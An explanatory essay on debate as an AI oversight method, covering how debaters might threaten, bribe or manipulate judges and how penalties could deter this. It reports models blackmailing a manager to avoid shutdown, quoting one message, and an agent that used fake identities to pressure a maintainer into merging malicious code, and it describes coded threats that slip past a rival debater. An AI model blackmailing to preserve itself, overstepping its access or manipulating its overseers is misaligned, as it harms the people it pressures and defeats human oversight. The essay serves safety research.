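# Deterring threats and manipulation by AI debaters: rewards, penalties and their failure modes

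## How debate oversight works and where threats enter it

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems. Two systems argue against each other over a question, and a judge (a person, or an AI model weaker than the debaters) decides which won. In training, the verdict determines each debater's reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* as a way to get useful feedback on answers that a person could not check alone. However, a debater rewarded for winning can gain from frightening or bribing the judge as well as from arguing well. Designers therefore need penalties that outweigh any gain from such tactics, and how well those penalties work depends a lot on how the debate is set up.

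### Why a judge might need a second system

Developers train most chat models partly on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards the kind they preferred. This works as long as people can tell good output from bad. For some tasks, they can demonstrate the right behaviour. For others, such as making a robot do a backflip, they can't demonstrate it but can recognise a good one. For harder tasks, a person can study an answer and its explanation and still miss what is wrong with it.

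Kovařík and Carey (2019) point out in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* that nobody could have trained AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, by asking experts to approve each move, because some of its moves looked strange or wrong to experts. Brown-Cohen and Kenton give a more everyday example in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A coding agent should write code that other people can maintain, and passing the tests doesn't show that it has.

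If the person can't find the flaw, another system about as capable as the first might. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same idea for systems that match or exceed people on a wide range of tasks. But the second system's criticism may also be wrong in a way that is just as hard to see, so it needs to be criticised too. In a debate, this continues until the dispute is narrow enough for the judge to settle.

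### The game, step by step

The simplest version in Irving and colleagues goes like this:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. (The two answers may be the same.)
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. The reward is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is exactly the other's loss, and each debater maximises its probability of winning.

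Suppose a person asks two debaters, Alice and Bob, where to go on vacation, and then judges their debate. Alice answers Alaska, which is hard to assess because there may be a better place that the person hasn't thought of. Bob answers Bali, which is warmer, and the person would probably side with him. Alice replies that Bali is out because the person's passport won't arrive in time. Bob counters that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind. It shouldn't stop as soon as the judge feels sure, because the judge might have felt sure of Bali before the passport came up, and sure of Alaska before hearing about the expedited service.

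If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, Bob should win, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. The debate therefore follows a single line of argument and leaves out nearly everything else one could say about beaches and weather. Similarly, an amateur can learn something about an opening move in Go from one game between strong players, even though the full tree of possible games is far too large to inspect.

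Debate can be described mathematically. Let H be a fast algorithm standing in for the judge, and q the question. If one system proposes an answer x, the judge can settle claims of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts". If a critic then replies with y, the first system wins only if there is an x such that H(q, x, y) accepts for every y. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question's length, optimal play can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, while the judge runs only a polynomial-time check. Irving and colleagues stress that this is an analogy. The theorem also assumes that H is an algorithm the designer picks to suit the problem. A judge whose verdict changes under a threat computes some other function, so the theorem does not apply to that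 judge.

### The central claim and self-play

Whether this helps with real judges depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat the claim as empirical, so it may hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it holds, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only their own).

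Their own test used handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image, named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, with a search algorithm making their moves, accuracy rose to 88.9%. In that version the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance; without the commitment, accuracy was 74.4%. This is decent evidence that an honest selection of facts beats a misleading one in this game. The test didn't measure resistance to coercion, because the players could only reveal true pixels.

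The 2018 proposal produces strong debaters through self-play, in which copies of one model play both sides and improve against each other, as in the training of Go programs. Shared weights keep the two sides about equally strong, which matters because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute. Self-play also gives the learner an opponent that improves at the same rate. But Irving and colleagues knew of no theory guaranteeing that self-play settles at the honest equilibrium. They describe a bad cycle in which both debaters become honest and lose the skill of pointing out lies because they no longer need it. One of them then goes back to lying and wins for a while. The same cycle could presumably occur with threats.

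### Training signal or advice

The original proposal uses debate to train the system, which can then state its answer without debating. In OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *AI safety via debate* (2018), Amodei and Irving likewise describe debate as a training signal for complex goals. Debate can also be run when a person has a decision to make. The person reads both sides and acts on the winning answer. Kovařík and Carey refer to this use when they describe debate as a scheme for safely receiving advice from highly capable systems.

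Penalties work very differently during training and at decision time. During training, a lower reward changes the model's weights, so a penalty can make a tactic rarer. At decision time, the weights don't change unless someone feeds the transcript back into training. The person judging can discard the answer or stop the debater, but only after reading the threat. The judge also differs. Judging every training debate would take too much human time, so Irving and colleagues suggest training models to predict the human verdict. A threat made in training would then mostly reach a model, and it would matter only if the text shifted that model's output, whether or not the model can feel fear.

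### Consultancy and the proposer-critic form

Researchers test whether an opposing debater helps the judge by comparing debate with a setup in which one expert argues unopposed. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) call this setup consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their judges answered questions about long stories that they could not read. A consultant who had read the story argued for one of two answers, the wrong one half of the time, and the judge could ask questions. The researchers intended consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which nobody contradicts an unreliable expert. Judges reached 84% accuracy with human debaters and 74% with human consultants. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the difference disappeared.

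More recent results look better for human judges than for model judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after, but changed little with consultancy (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The judges were choosing between two statements, so 57.6% is still far from reliable. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

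Much of the recent work also drops the symmetry of the 2018 game. In proposer-critic debate, one system proposes a solution and the other criticises it without offering a rival answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the critic agree with the proposer if it finds no fault. Both can win or both can lose, so their version isn't zero-sum. They tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge on code and logic puzzles, and debate gave more accurate verdicts than consultancy in three. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

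Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) went further and trained a model this way in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the research paper that Brown-Cohen and Kenton summarise. One Gemini model took both roles in self-play, with Alice writing a solution to a mathematics problem and Bob writing a critique. A weaker model, kept fixed during training, judged each exchange eight times. Alice's reward r was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was 1 − r, so if six of the eight votes went to Alice, she received 0.75 and he received 0.25. Because the two rewards always add up to one, the incentives are the same as in a zero-sum game. Alice's accuracy peaked about two percentage points higher than that of a model trained without a critic, and it held up over many more training steps.

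### How a threat earns reward

Neither r nor 1 − r includes a term for whether Alice's solution is correct. In Kovařík and Carey's formal model, a debater's reward is a function of the finished dialogue and the result of any check the judge carries out. The designer wants the distance between the winning answer and the truth to be small, but that distance is not part of the reward. Training therefore favours any statement that makes a favourable verdict more likely, whatever the reason.

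In the vacation debate, Bob can answer the passport objection by mentioning the expedited service. Or he could write, "Pick Alaska, and your employer gets your browsing history." If the threat wins more often, training will make replies like it more common, regardless of how good Bali is. The model needn't intend this, since training reinforces the text that preceded a win. Because both sides share weights, Alice learns the tactic too.

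Kovařík and Carey list attempts to manipulate the judge by bribery or coercion among the obstacles that real debates might face and that their simple model leaves out. They add that the debater need not be able to carry out its promises and threats, as long as the judge believes it can. Cutting a model off from email and the internet therefore doesn't remove the problem by itself. The judge also has to know about the restriction and trust it, and a person overseeing a system more capable than they are has some reason to doubt it.

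The belief can be quite weak. As a rough model, a judge gives in when the probability they attach to the threat, times the harm, exceeds what the right verdict is worth to them. In training that worth may be very small. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, paid their human judges a bonus of $0.50 for a correct verdict. On money alone, a 1% chance of losing $100 already outweighs that. (People also care about being right and resent being pushed around, so the real threshold is probably higher.)

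Liu and colleagues tested whether tactics milder than threats move verdicts, and found that they do. Each of 369 participants read one AI-written debate about a detective story with a known culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a tactic aimed at a bias in human judgment: anchoring on early information, sheer length, jargon or fallacious reasoning. The manipulating side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Verdicts shifted towards the manipulating side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), though no single tactic had a statistically significant effect on its own. The sample also leans towards tactics that work, since Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the manipulation had already swayed at least one AI judge. Still, this is fairly direct evidence that things other than the truth can move a human verdict. The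 study doesn't show how far a threat would move one, and a threat could well backfire.

Irving and colleagues expect the rival debater to expose threats and manipulation, and they would have the judge punish misleading behaviour once it is exposed. Any such punishment requires deciding what is forbidden, how to establish a breach, and what the penalty is.

For some rules the answers are easy. Kenton and colleagues found in early runs that Bob won on almost every problem by writing at great length, which exploited the judge's taste for long answers. They responded with a word limit of 50, 100 or 150 words on critiques. A program can count the words, and the cost was a deduction proportional to the excess. In symbols, with w words, a limit of L and a constant k that sets the severity, Bob's reward became

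(1 − r) − k · max(0, w − L).

The penalty for a missing or malformed reasoning section was harsher. It replaced the player's whole reward with −1, which was worse than losing every vote.

No one can count threats this way. Kovařík and Carey observe that a designer can automatically ban the repetition of a particular string, but must rely on the judge to notice when a debater has merely rephrased a point. A threat is much more like the rephrased point. "I would hate for your employer to misread your browsing history" contains no word that a filter could sensibly forbid, and it may even be sincere advice. In the basic game, the judge has to decide whether it was a threat, despite being its target. The size of the penalty is no easier to set, because a penalty deters only if it outweighs what the debater can gain from the threat, after allowing for threats that go unreported.

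## Coercion, blackmail and manipulation told apart from persuasion

A judge has to recognise a threat before penalising it, and everyday usage is too loose to help much. People call a stern warning a threat and almost any persuasion they dislike manipulation. A rule for debaters needs definitions that two careful readers would apply to the same sentence in the same way. Philosophers have worked on such definitions for decades, mostly to settle when an agreement binds someone or who deserves blame for an act. Their work supplies most of what a rule writer needs, but some of the definitions fail in debate because they were meant to protect the person under pressure, and a debate rule also has to protect the verdict.

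### When a proposal is a threat

Most modern work on coercion builds on Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969). In the simplified version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives, P coerces Q if and only if:

1. P aims to keep Q from doing A.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. The claim indicates that if Q does A, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing A less desirable to Q than not doing it.
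4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do A.
6. Part of Q's reason for not doing A is to make that consequence less likely.

In a debate, P is a debater, Q is the judge, and A is the act of ruling for the other side. The third condition separates threats from warnings by requiring that the harm come from P. The fourth requires only that Q believe the threat, so P can coerce Q by bluffing.

The last two conditions, credibility and success, don't belong in a rule. If the penalty applied only when the judge gave in, a failed threat would go unpunished, and a debater could try one in every debate. Most philosophers seem to accept that coercion has to succeed, but some reserve the word "coerciveness" for a quality of the attempt. According to the encyclopedia entry, whether a threat works may depend only on the target's mood. A rule should therefore cover the attempt. It can also leave out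 credibility, because a threat that one judge dismisses may frighten another.

Threats and offers share the logical form "P will bring about C if and only if Q does A", which fits both a robber and a salesman who gives a vacation package only to people who pay. To tell the two apart, philosophers compare the proposal with a baseline, which is how things would be for Q without it. They split the proposal into its two "if" statements, take the one whose outcome Q likes less, and check whether it leaves Q worse off than the baseline. The robber's is "if you keep your valuables, I'll hurt you". People who keep their valuables don't normally get hurt, so this is a threat. The salesman's is "if you don't pay, you get no vacation". The customer had no vacation to begin with, so this is an offer. By this test, a debater who threatens harm for refusal is still making a threat even if it also promises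 a reward for compliance.

Choosing the baseline is difficult. Nozick called it the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. In his example, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes one day to skip the beating if the slave does some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens but a threat compared with what ought to happen, and "threat" is clearly the right answer. When the two baselines differ, Nozick used the one that the recipient of the proposal prefers.

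Training could open the same gap. Suppose debaters routinely publish something embarrassing about any judge who rules against them, and one of them now promises to keep quiet in return for a win. Compared with what usually happens, this is an offer, so a rule based on debaters' usual behavior would get weaker as threats became more common. Comparing a proposal with what people expect is also unreliable in ordinary trade. Harry Frankfurt's objection to Nozick, as the lecture handout *Coercion* (2026) presents it, is that a merchant who raises prices leaves his customers worse off than before but has only made them a poorer offer.

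Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) instead uses a moral baseline, under which a proposal is a threat if the speaker indicates that refusal will leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be. Often the test is whether the speaker proposes to violate the recipient's rights. The threat coerces if the recipient also has no reasonable choice except to give in. Someone threatened with a beating might have no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but they would still have a reasonable alternative to committing murder.

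The first half of Wertheimer's test suits debate well because designers can list in advance what a judge is entitled to whatever the verdict, such as physical safety, private correspondence and full pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes Allen Wood, who prefers to use words like "coercion" for objective facts and not for moral judgments. A written list largely meets that concern, because checking a sentence against it takes no moral theory. Wertheimer allowed several baselines, depending on what is at issue, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, so choosing one for debates is legitimate. The second half of his test fits poorly because it would excuse mild threats, which designers also want to prevent.

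Blackmailers often threaten something they have every right to do, such as telling a spouse about an affair. This is a problem for any test based on whether the threatened act is wrong, such as Mitchell Berman's view that a threat is wrongful when it would be wrong to carry it out. Stephen White instead objects to the link between the act and the demand. The blackmailer makes the victim responsible for whether the threat is carried out, and in many cases the victim shouldn't have to bear that responsibility. White's objection also applies to debate, where the verdict should depend on the answers and not on what a debater might do afterwards.

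If the link is the problem, a debate rule can mostly do without a baseline. Philosophers need one to separate threats from offers because they want to permit most offers. A debate designer wants to forbid both when the price is the verdict. A turn would break such a rule if it states or implies that:

- the debater, or someone acting for it, will help or harm anyone in response to the verdict (carrying out the proposed answer doesn't count); or
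- the judge will personally gain or suffer for having ruled a certain way, when that has no bearing on the question.

The second clause covers harms that the debater doesn't claim to control. It will sometimes cover an honest remark, such as a reminder that the judge could lose her job if the bridge she approves falls down. Penalizing that remark does little harm during training, because her job has no bearing on whether the bridge is safe. But when someone uses a debate to make her own decision, the effect on her job may well be relevant, and then the remark is fair.

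In the vacation debate, where Bob argues for Bali, the terms come out like this:

| Term | What the debater does | Bob's version |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Describes a harm that will follow from a choice through causes it doesn't control | "The road to the Alaska lodge floods in June." |
| Threat | Indicates that it will leave the judge worse off than the baseline unless the judge complies | "Pick Alaska, and I'll cancel your flights." |
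| Blackmail | Threatens to reveal damaging information | "Pick Alaska, and your employer gets your browsing history." |
| Offer | Indicates that it will leave the judge better off than the baseline if the judge accepts | "If you go to Bali, I can plan each day for you." |
| Bribe | Makes an offer in return for the verdict | "Rule for me, and I'll double your fee." |
| Deception | Tries to give the judge a belief that it takes to be false | "No airline flies to Alaska in June." |
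| Manipulation | Exploits a weakness in the judge's judgment | Ten paragraphs of meteorological jargon |

### Deception and manipulation

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) say that existing definitions of deception have a common core, the intention to make someone believe something the speaker thinks is false. Outright lies are the easier kind of deception to police. Kovařík and Carey leave them out of their simplest model, reasoning that a lie doesn't help a debater if the opponent can point it out and the judge can test and penalise it. But true statements can also mislead. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, someone who wants to keep a traveller off a plane tells them about real recent crashes, and a fact-check would find no error.

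Manipulation is harder to define. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This covers framing effects. Some evidence suggests, for example, that patients are more likely to choose an operation if told that 90% survive it than if told that 10% die. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the definition doesn't cover nagging, guilt trips or peer pressure, which are obvious to the target. Robert Noggle's 1996 account treats manipulation as a kind of trickery, in which the manipulator tries to produce a false belief, excessive attention to something less relevant, or an emotion that doesn't suit the situation. This account doesn't cover nagging either. Other philosophers define manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, as when a doctor lets a patient see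 how upset the doctor will be if the patient refuses a drug. This definition covers nagging but not simple misdirection.

Defining manipulation as all non-rational influence is too broad, since it would include graphic pictures of the damage smoking does. In 1978, Joel Rudinow combined the narrower accounts by proposing that a manipulator either uses deception or plays on a supposed weakness of the target. For debates, it makes sense to handle deception separately and keep "manipulation" for exploiting a weakness in the judge's judgment.

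Felicia Ackerman doubts that any set of conditions could capture everything people call manipulation. Anne Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the particular feature that makes an influence look suspect and asking whether influence of that sort is a problem. This is good advice for rule writers, who can ban invented witnesses or unexplained jargon without defining manipulation in general.

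Carroll and colleagues characterise manipulation by AI systems with four criteria: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Each criterion identifies something useful in the recommender systems and language models they discuss, but all four are difficult to use in a debate rule.

By their definition, a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward in training. Every persuasive debate turn does that, honest or not, so incentive can't separate good turns from bad ones. (It does explain why chat models trained on users' approval may learn to manipulate them.)

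Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system only if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. An honest debater also plans its turns around the verdict, so a rule would have to depend on whether the debater planned to exploit a weakness. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that there's no consensus on how to measure intent, and some proposed tests need access to the system's model of the world, which is rarely available. But they worry that a definition without intent would catch accidents, such as a covert and harmful action that a system tries once while exploring.

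That worry is serious when assigning blame, but it matters much less for a training penalty, which should make manipulative sentences rarer whether or not the model planned them. Michael Klenk's account seems closer to what training would produce. In his view, someone can manipulate without planning to mislead anyone, by disregarding whether their influence reveals reasons to the target.

Covertness distinguishes types of influence by what the target knows. According to Carroll and colleagues, people who are aware of an influence count as persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they don't. Manipulation probably requires some unawareness. A judge can't apply this test to herself, because a tactic she has noticed is no longer covert. A tactic also stops being covert when the other debater exposes it, but that doesn't make it fair. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which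 is about regulation, treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but cautions that relying on it can backfire. Debate looks like a case where it would.

Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action is harmful if the person would have been better off without it. In a debate, the obvious harm is a wrong verdict. But designers run the debate because they don't know which verdict is right, so they can't check for this harm. A debater that manipulated the judge into a correct verdict would also escape a penalty for harm, and would get practice at manipulation for the next debate.

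### Five turns to test a rule

Suppose a chemical plant wants to restart a boiler under a new maintenance plan. Alice argues that the plan is sound, Bob argues that it isn't, and one person judges.

Bob might write, "If the plant follows this plan, the relief valve will stick and the boiler could burst." If this warning is true, a rule must allow it, however alarming it is. Nozick's third condition correctly allows it, because Bob won't cause the explosion. A rule based only on how much pressure the judge feels would wrongly forbid it. Joel Feinberg measures coercive pressure by how frightening and unwelcome the target finds the consequence, but he also requires the coercer to have taken control of whether it happens. That requirement matters a lot for AI systems, because if Bob also operates the plant's valves, the same sentence could be a threat. The judge therefore needs to know what each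 debater controls. If the warning is false, it is deception, and a rule against false claims should deal with it.

Suppose Bob writes, "Rule for Alice, and I'll publish your emails." A rule should forbid this whether or not Bob has any emails and whether or not the judge believes him. Nozick's full definition does not cover the threat if the judge rules for Alice anyway. Berman's test does not cover it if Bob would be entitled to publish what the emails reveal. A ban on covert influence would also miss it, because the threat is open, even though it is probably the clearest violation of the five. Carroll and colleagues would class it as coercion, so a rule needs to name coercion as well as manipulation.

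A bribe, such as "Rule for me, and I'll get you a bonus," fits the philosophical definitions less well. It is an offer by both Nozick's baseline and Wertheimer's, because a judge who refuses is no worse off. Some philosophers think offers can coerce, for instance when they are irresistible or when the speaker has blocked the target's better options, but neither applies to a modest bonus. A judge who knowingly takes the money would even count as persuaded under the test of awareness and assent.

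The definitions miss bribes because they cover only wrongs done to the judge, and the bribe here harms the people who work next to the boiler. A rule therefore has to ban bribes separately. It should still let Alice offer to inspect the valve every week if that's part of the plan under debate.

In the hardest turn to classify, Bob describes in detail the burns that workers suffered in three boiler explosions. All three happened, but none involved this kind of valve, and he doesn't mention the thousands of similar boilers that run safely. The turn contains no proposal, and a check for false statements would miss it because it contains none. A ban on non-rational influence would catch it, but would also forbid vivid descriptions of relevant injuries. Noggle's standard correctly classes it as manipulation in principle, because the fear is out of proportion and the judge's attention is on the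 wrong cases. But applying that standard requires knowing how dangerous this boiler is, which is what the judge is trying to find out.

A rule can't ban debaters from selecting which facts to present either, because they can make only a limited number of statements. In Kovařík and Carey's simplest model, choosing which true facts to reveal is their only move. Some selections are still unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on manipulation compares the situation to a crowded subway car, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other. A man who uses the crush to push a rival for a job out of the door is still at fault. The most workable rule is probably procedural. Bob may describe the explosions, but if Alice or the judge asks how they compare with this boiler, he has to answer, and a false or evasive answer counts as the violation.

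In the last turn, Bob writes, "Future AI systems will read this transcript, and they'll remember how judges ruled." He promises no action and names no harm, and he may be right about the transcript. Under Nozick's third condition, this isn't a threat because Bob himself won't bring anything about, which seems wrong. Gregory Whitfield describes manipulation as involving methods that obscure the speaker's intentions and make them deniable, and that fits Bob's sentence better.

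The rule's clause on personal consequences should forbid Bob from bringing up what later AI systems will remember, since that has no bearing on a boiler. The same clause covers his earlier remark that he would hate for an employer to misread the judge's browsing history, and nobody has to prove what he meant by it. If the question were whether AI systems will hold grudges, he could fairly raise what they will remember.

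A judge could reasonably worry about hints like this instead of ignoring them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Coercion* notes that once someone has defied a threat, carrying it out is typically irrational because it is futile. By that reasoning, a future system would gain nothing from punishing a judge for an old verdict. But the supplement mentions an exception for cases where the threatener gains a reputation, and it could apply here. If the same people judge thousands of debates, punishing one of them might influence the rest.

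### Blackmail and pressure outside debate

The nearest evidence on how often AI debaters would write such things comes from other settings. The evidence on blackmail comes mainly from Anthropic. *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Nolan, 2025) describes the company's safety report on Claude Opus 4, a model that often turned to blackmail in a fictional test to avoid a shutdown. Anthropic then published a broader study, "Agentic Misalignment", that covered models from several developers.

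The researchers placed each model in a fictitious company, with a business goal, access to sensitive information and the ability to send email. In the blackmail scenario, the model learned that a manager was about to shut it down and was having an affair. The setup discouraged it from discussing the threat with human colleagues. According to The Decoder, nobody prompted Claude Opus 4 to act maliciously, and in a text-only version of the test it chose blackmail 96% of the time. Fortune (2025) reports rates of 96% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

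One of the messages, which Heise's *Study* quotes, shows why tone is a poor guide. It began as a warning might, with "I must inform you", and said that everyone relevant would receive documentation of the affair if the deletion went ahead. It then made something like an offer that "this information will remain confidential" if the manager cancelled the deletion. The message is blackmail by the definitions above because the model controlled both outcomes and tied them to the manager's decision.

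The high rates need careful reading because the tests were contrived. Anthropic called one variant, in which a model could kill an executive by cancelling an emergency alert, "extremely contrived". The ordinary blackmail test was less so, but it still gave the model a secret and a deadline while steering it away from its colleagues, so 96% is the rate in a situation that pointed towards blackmail. The rates alone also can't rule out that a model was just continuing a story and has no tendency to blackmail real people. Comparisons between developers are even less reliable, because Anthropic tailored the scenarios to its own models. The figures are for 2025 models and may not hold for newer ones.

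Still, this is decent evidence that models from several companies can write a specific, conditional threat without instructions to do so, so debate training would only have to reward that ability. It is much less clear how often a trained debater would use it. The models in these tests were trying to avoid replacement, not to win an argument. They also knew a damaging secret about the person who could stop them, while a debater that knows nothing about its judge would have to bluff.

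A more recent case involved a real person. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, published findings from 122 runs of its cybersecurity challenges. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It created fake online identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer caught the malicious code and refused to approve it.

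Much like a debate judge, the maintainer had to accept or reject a submission from a system that stood to gain from approval whatever the code's merits. Inventing supporters is deception, and having them all urge the same thing is a kind of peer pressure. The institute mentions no threat in its account, so the case is evidence about manipulation but offers little about coercion. Mitchell (2026), in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code*, reports that cybersecurity specialists responded by warning about approval processes that rely on a single person's judgment. A debate with one judge has the same weakness.

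The testers had given the agents internet access and disabled the standard safety classifiers, so the 8% of runs with unsanctioned actions isn't an estimate for ordinary use. According to the institute's technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, it is also unclear how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. That would matter a great deal for blame, but a rule against invented supporters would apply whether or not the model recognised this.

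This setting was also harder for the target than a debate should be. The maintainer had no opponent of the agent to check who the supporters were. In a debate, the other side could win by pointing out that the supporters didn't exist.

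## The argument that a rival debater deters threats

The usual answer to the problem of threats is that the other debater will report them. In the boiler debate, Bob writes, "Rule for Alice, and I'll publish your emails." Alice tells the judge that this is a threat, the judge rules for her, and training makes sentences like Bob's less common. The reasoning has four premises:

1. The rival notices the threat.
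2. The rival gains by exposing it to the judge.
3. The judge recognises the threat once the rival has pointed it out.
4. The judge is free to punish it.

If all four hold, a threat loses a debate that the debater might otherwise have won, so a skilled debater won't make one.

They have to hold together, which is more demanding than it looks. Say Bob wins 50% of his debates honestly, 90% with a threat that goes unpunished, and none when the judge punishes him. Threatening then pays unless punishment follows at least 44% of the time. If each premise holds in 80% of debates, independently of the others, punishment follows only 41% of the time, and Bob does slightly better by threatening. (These numbers are only illustrative, and a penalty harsher than losing the debate would change them.)

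### What the 2018 proposal says

Parts of this argument appear in two places in Irving and colleagues' paper, though they don't set it out in this form. One is a passage on why debate might favour honesty. Debaters choose their own answers, so nobody has to defend a falsehood, as a lawyer or a competitive debater sometimes must. To discourage misleading statements, Irving and colleagues would still instruct the judge to punish misleading behaviour that the other player reveals, "even if the result of the game does not answer the original question".

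So if Alice shows that Bob misled the judge about Alaska, Bob forfeits the debate even if Bali is the better trip. The designer gives up a useful verdict on one question in return for better behaviour later. That's worthwhile in training, where one verdict matters little, but less so when somebody has to decide today whether to restart a boiler. Read literally, the instruction also doesn't cover threats, because a threat needn't mislead anyone, so a designer would have to add them.

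Under the same rules, Alice can win by finding a flaw in just one of Bob's arguments. This should make it easier for her to expose a threat, since she doesn't have to answer all of Bob's good points first. But Irving and colleagues suspected that judges might find the rule unintuitive. If Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still be tempted to believe the emotionally convincing one.

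In the second passage, on security, Irving and colleagues accept that a sufficiently strong misaligned system may be able to talk a person into doing something dangerous, which they call a mind hack. They think a single short sentence is unlikely to be enough, so they would keep statements short so that a hack needs many of them. The rival then gets a turn before the hack is complete and can win by pointing it out.

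Short turns seem like a good defence against slow persuasion, which a rival can interrupt, but they do much less against threats. Bob's threat about the emails is eight words long, so the judge has read all of it before Alice can reply.

### Why exposure works better on lies

Kovařík and Carey rely on the same reasoning when they leave lies out of feature debate, their simplest model. In this model, the world is an endless list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the answer to the question is some function of those values. Both debaters know every value. In each turn, a debater states the value of one feature, and the judge can check only one feature in the whole debate.

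One check is enough to deter lying. If Bob claims that feature 7 is 0.9 when it is really 0.2, Alice knows the claim is false and says so. The judge uses the check on feature 7, finds 0.2, and penalises Bob. Bob can foresee this, so lying is a bad move.

The premises hold here because of how the game is set up. Alice notices because she knows everything, and she speaks up because the game is zero-sum. The check settles who is right, and the judge follows a fixed rule that no debater can influence. Real debates are messier, even when the concern is lies. Michael and colleagues point out that a judge can't always settle whether a debater has lied.

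Threats fit the model much worse, because a threat can work without being false. The judge has no equivalent of feature 7 to look up. "I'll publish your emails" is about what Bob will do after the verdict, and the only direct test is to rule against him. Kovařík and Carey mention an extension of their general model in which some checks have dangerous side effects and can bypass the debate to decide the debaters' rewards. Defying a threat is a bit like such a check, except that the result comes too late to inform the verdict.

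A bigger difference is what exposure does to the tactic itself. Once the judge has seen that feature 7 is 0.2, Bob's claim of 0.9 stops influencing the verdict, so the lie fails even if the judge never gets around to punishing him. When Alice says "that's a threat", the judge probably knew already, and Bob can still publish the emails. Her objection may even make the danger more vivid. Deterring threats therefore depends almost entirely on punishment, and the person who has to punish is the one under threat. (A judge may be too frightened to do it, which is a separate problem.)

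Bluffs are a partial exception. If Bob has no access to the emails, Alice can say so, and if the judge can confirm it, the threat loses its force, much as a lie does when it is exposed. The judge already needs to know what each debater controls in order to tell threats from warnings, and that information would also expose a bluff. But if Bob does have the emails, the same information confirms that he can carry out his threat.

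Threats are easier to expose than lies in one respect. Alice has to know about relief valves to catch a false claim about one, but she and the judge can catch an open threat just by reading the transcript. Recognising an open threat probably isn't the hard part when the debaters are equally capable, but it gets harder when the threat is less open or the debaters are less equal.

### Coded threats

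If the judge did something at the Harrogate conference that she would rather keep quiet, Bob might end a paragraph about valve maintenance with "as anyone who was at the Harrogate conference will remember". Alice would mistake this threat for a dull aside and move on.

Self-play makes a coded threat harder to hide, because one copy can probably read a code that the other invents. But two copies with the same weights can still have different information. If Bob has seen the judge's old messages and Alice hasn't, she can't decode his remark. Kovařík and Carey list debaters with imperfect information as a natural extension of their model, but their argument about lies doesn't apply unchanged to that case, because a debater who doesn't know the truth can't point out the lie. Designers can reduce the difference in information by giving both debaters the same documents, ideally with nothing about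 the judge.

Alice might also catch the threat by seeing what Bob was thinking. In the training runs by Kenton and colleagues, this wasn't possible because each player reasoned privately and showed the other only its final response. Irving and colleagues instead suggested letting each debater read the other's activations (the numbers a network computes internally) from earlier turns. They expected this to make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute".

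*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version that also gives debaters transparency tools for inspecting each other's internals. A debater can win by presenting evidence of "problematic cognition" in its opponent. Debaters can cross-examine earlier copies of their opponent too, and the judge reads the answers. For example, Alice could ask the copy of Bob that wrote the aside why it brought up Harrogate.

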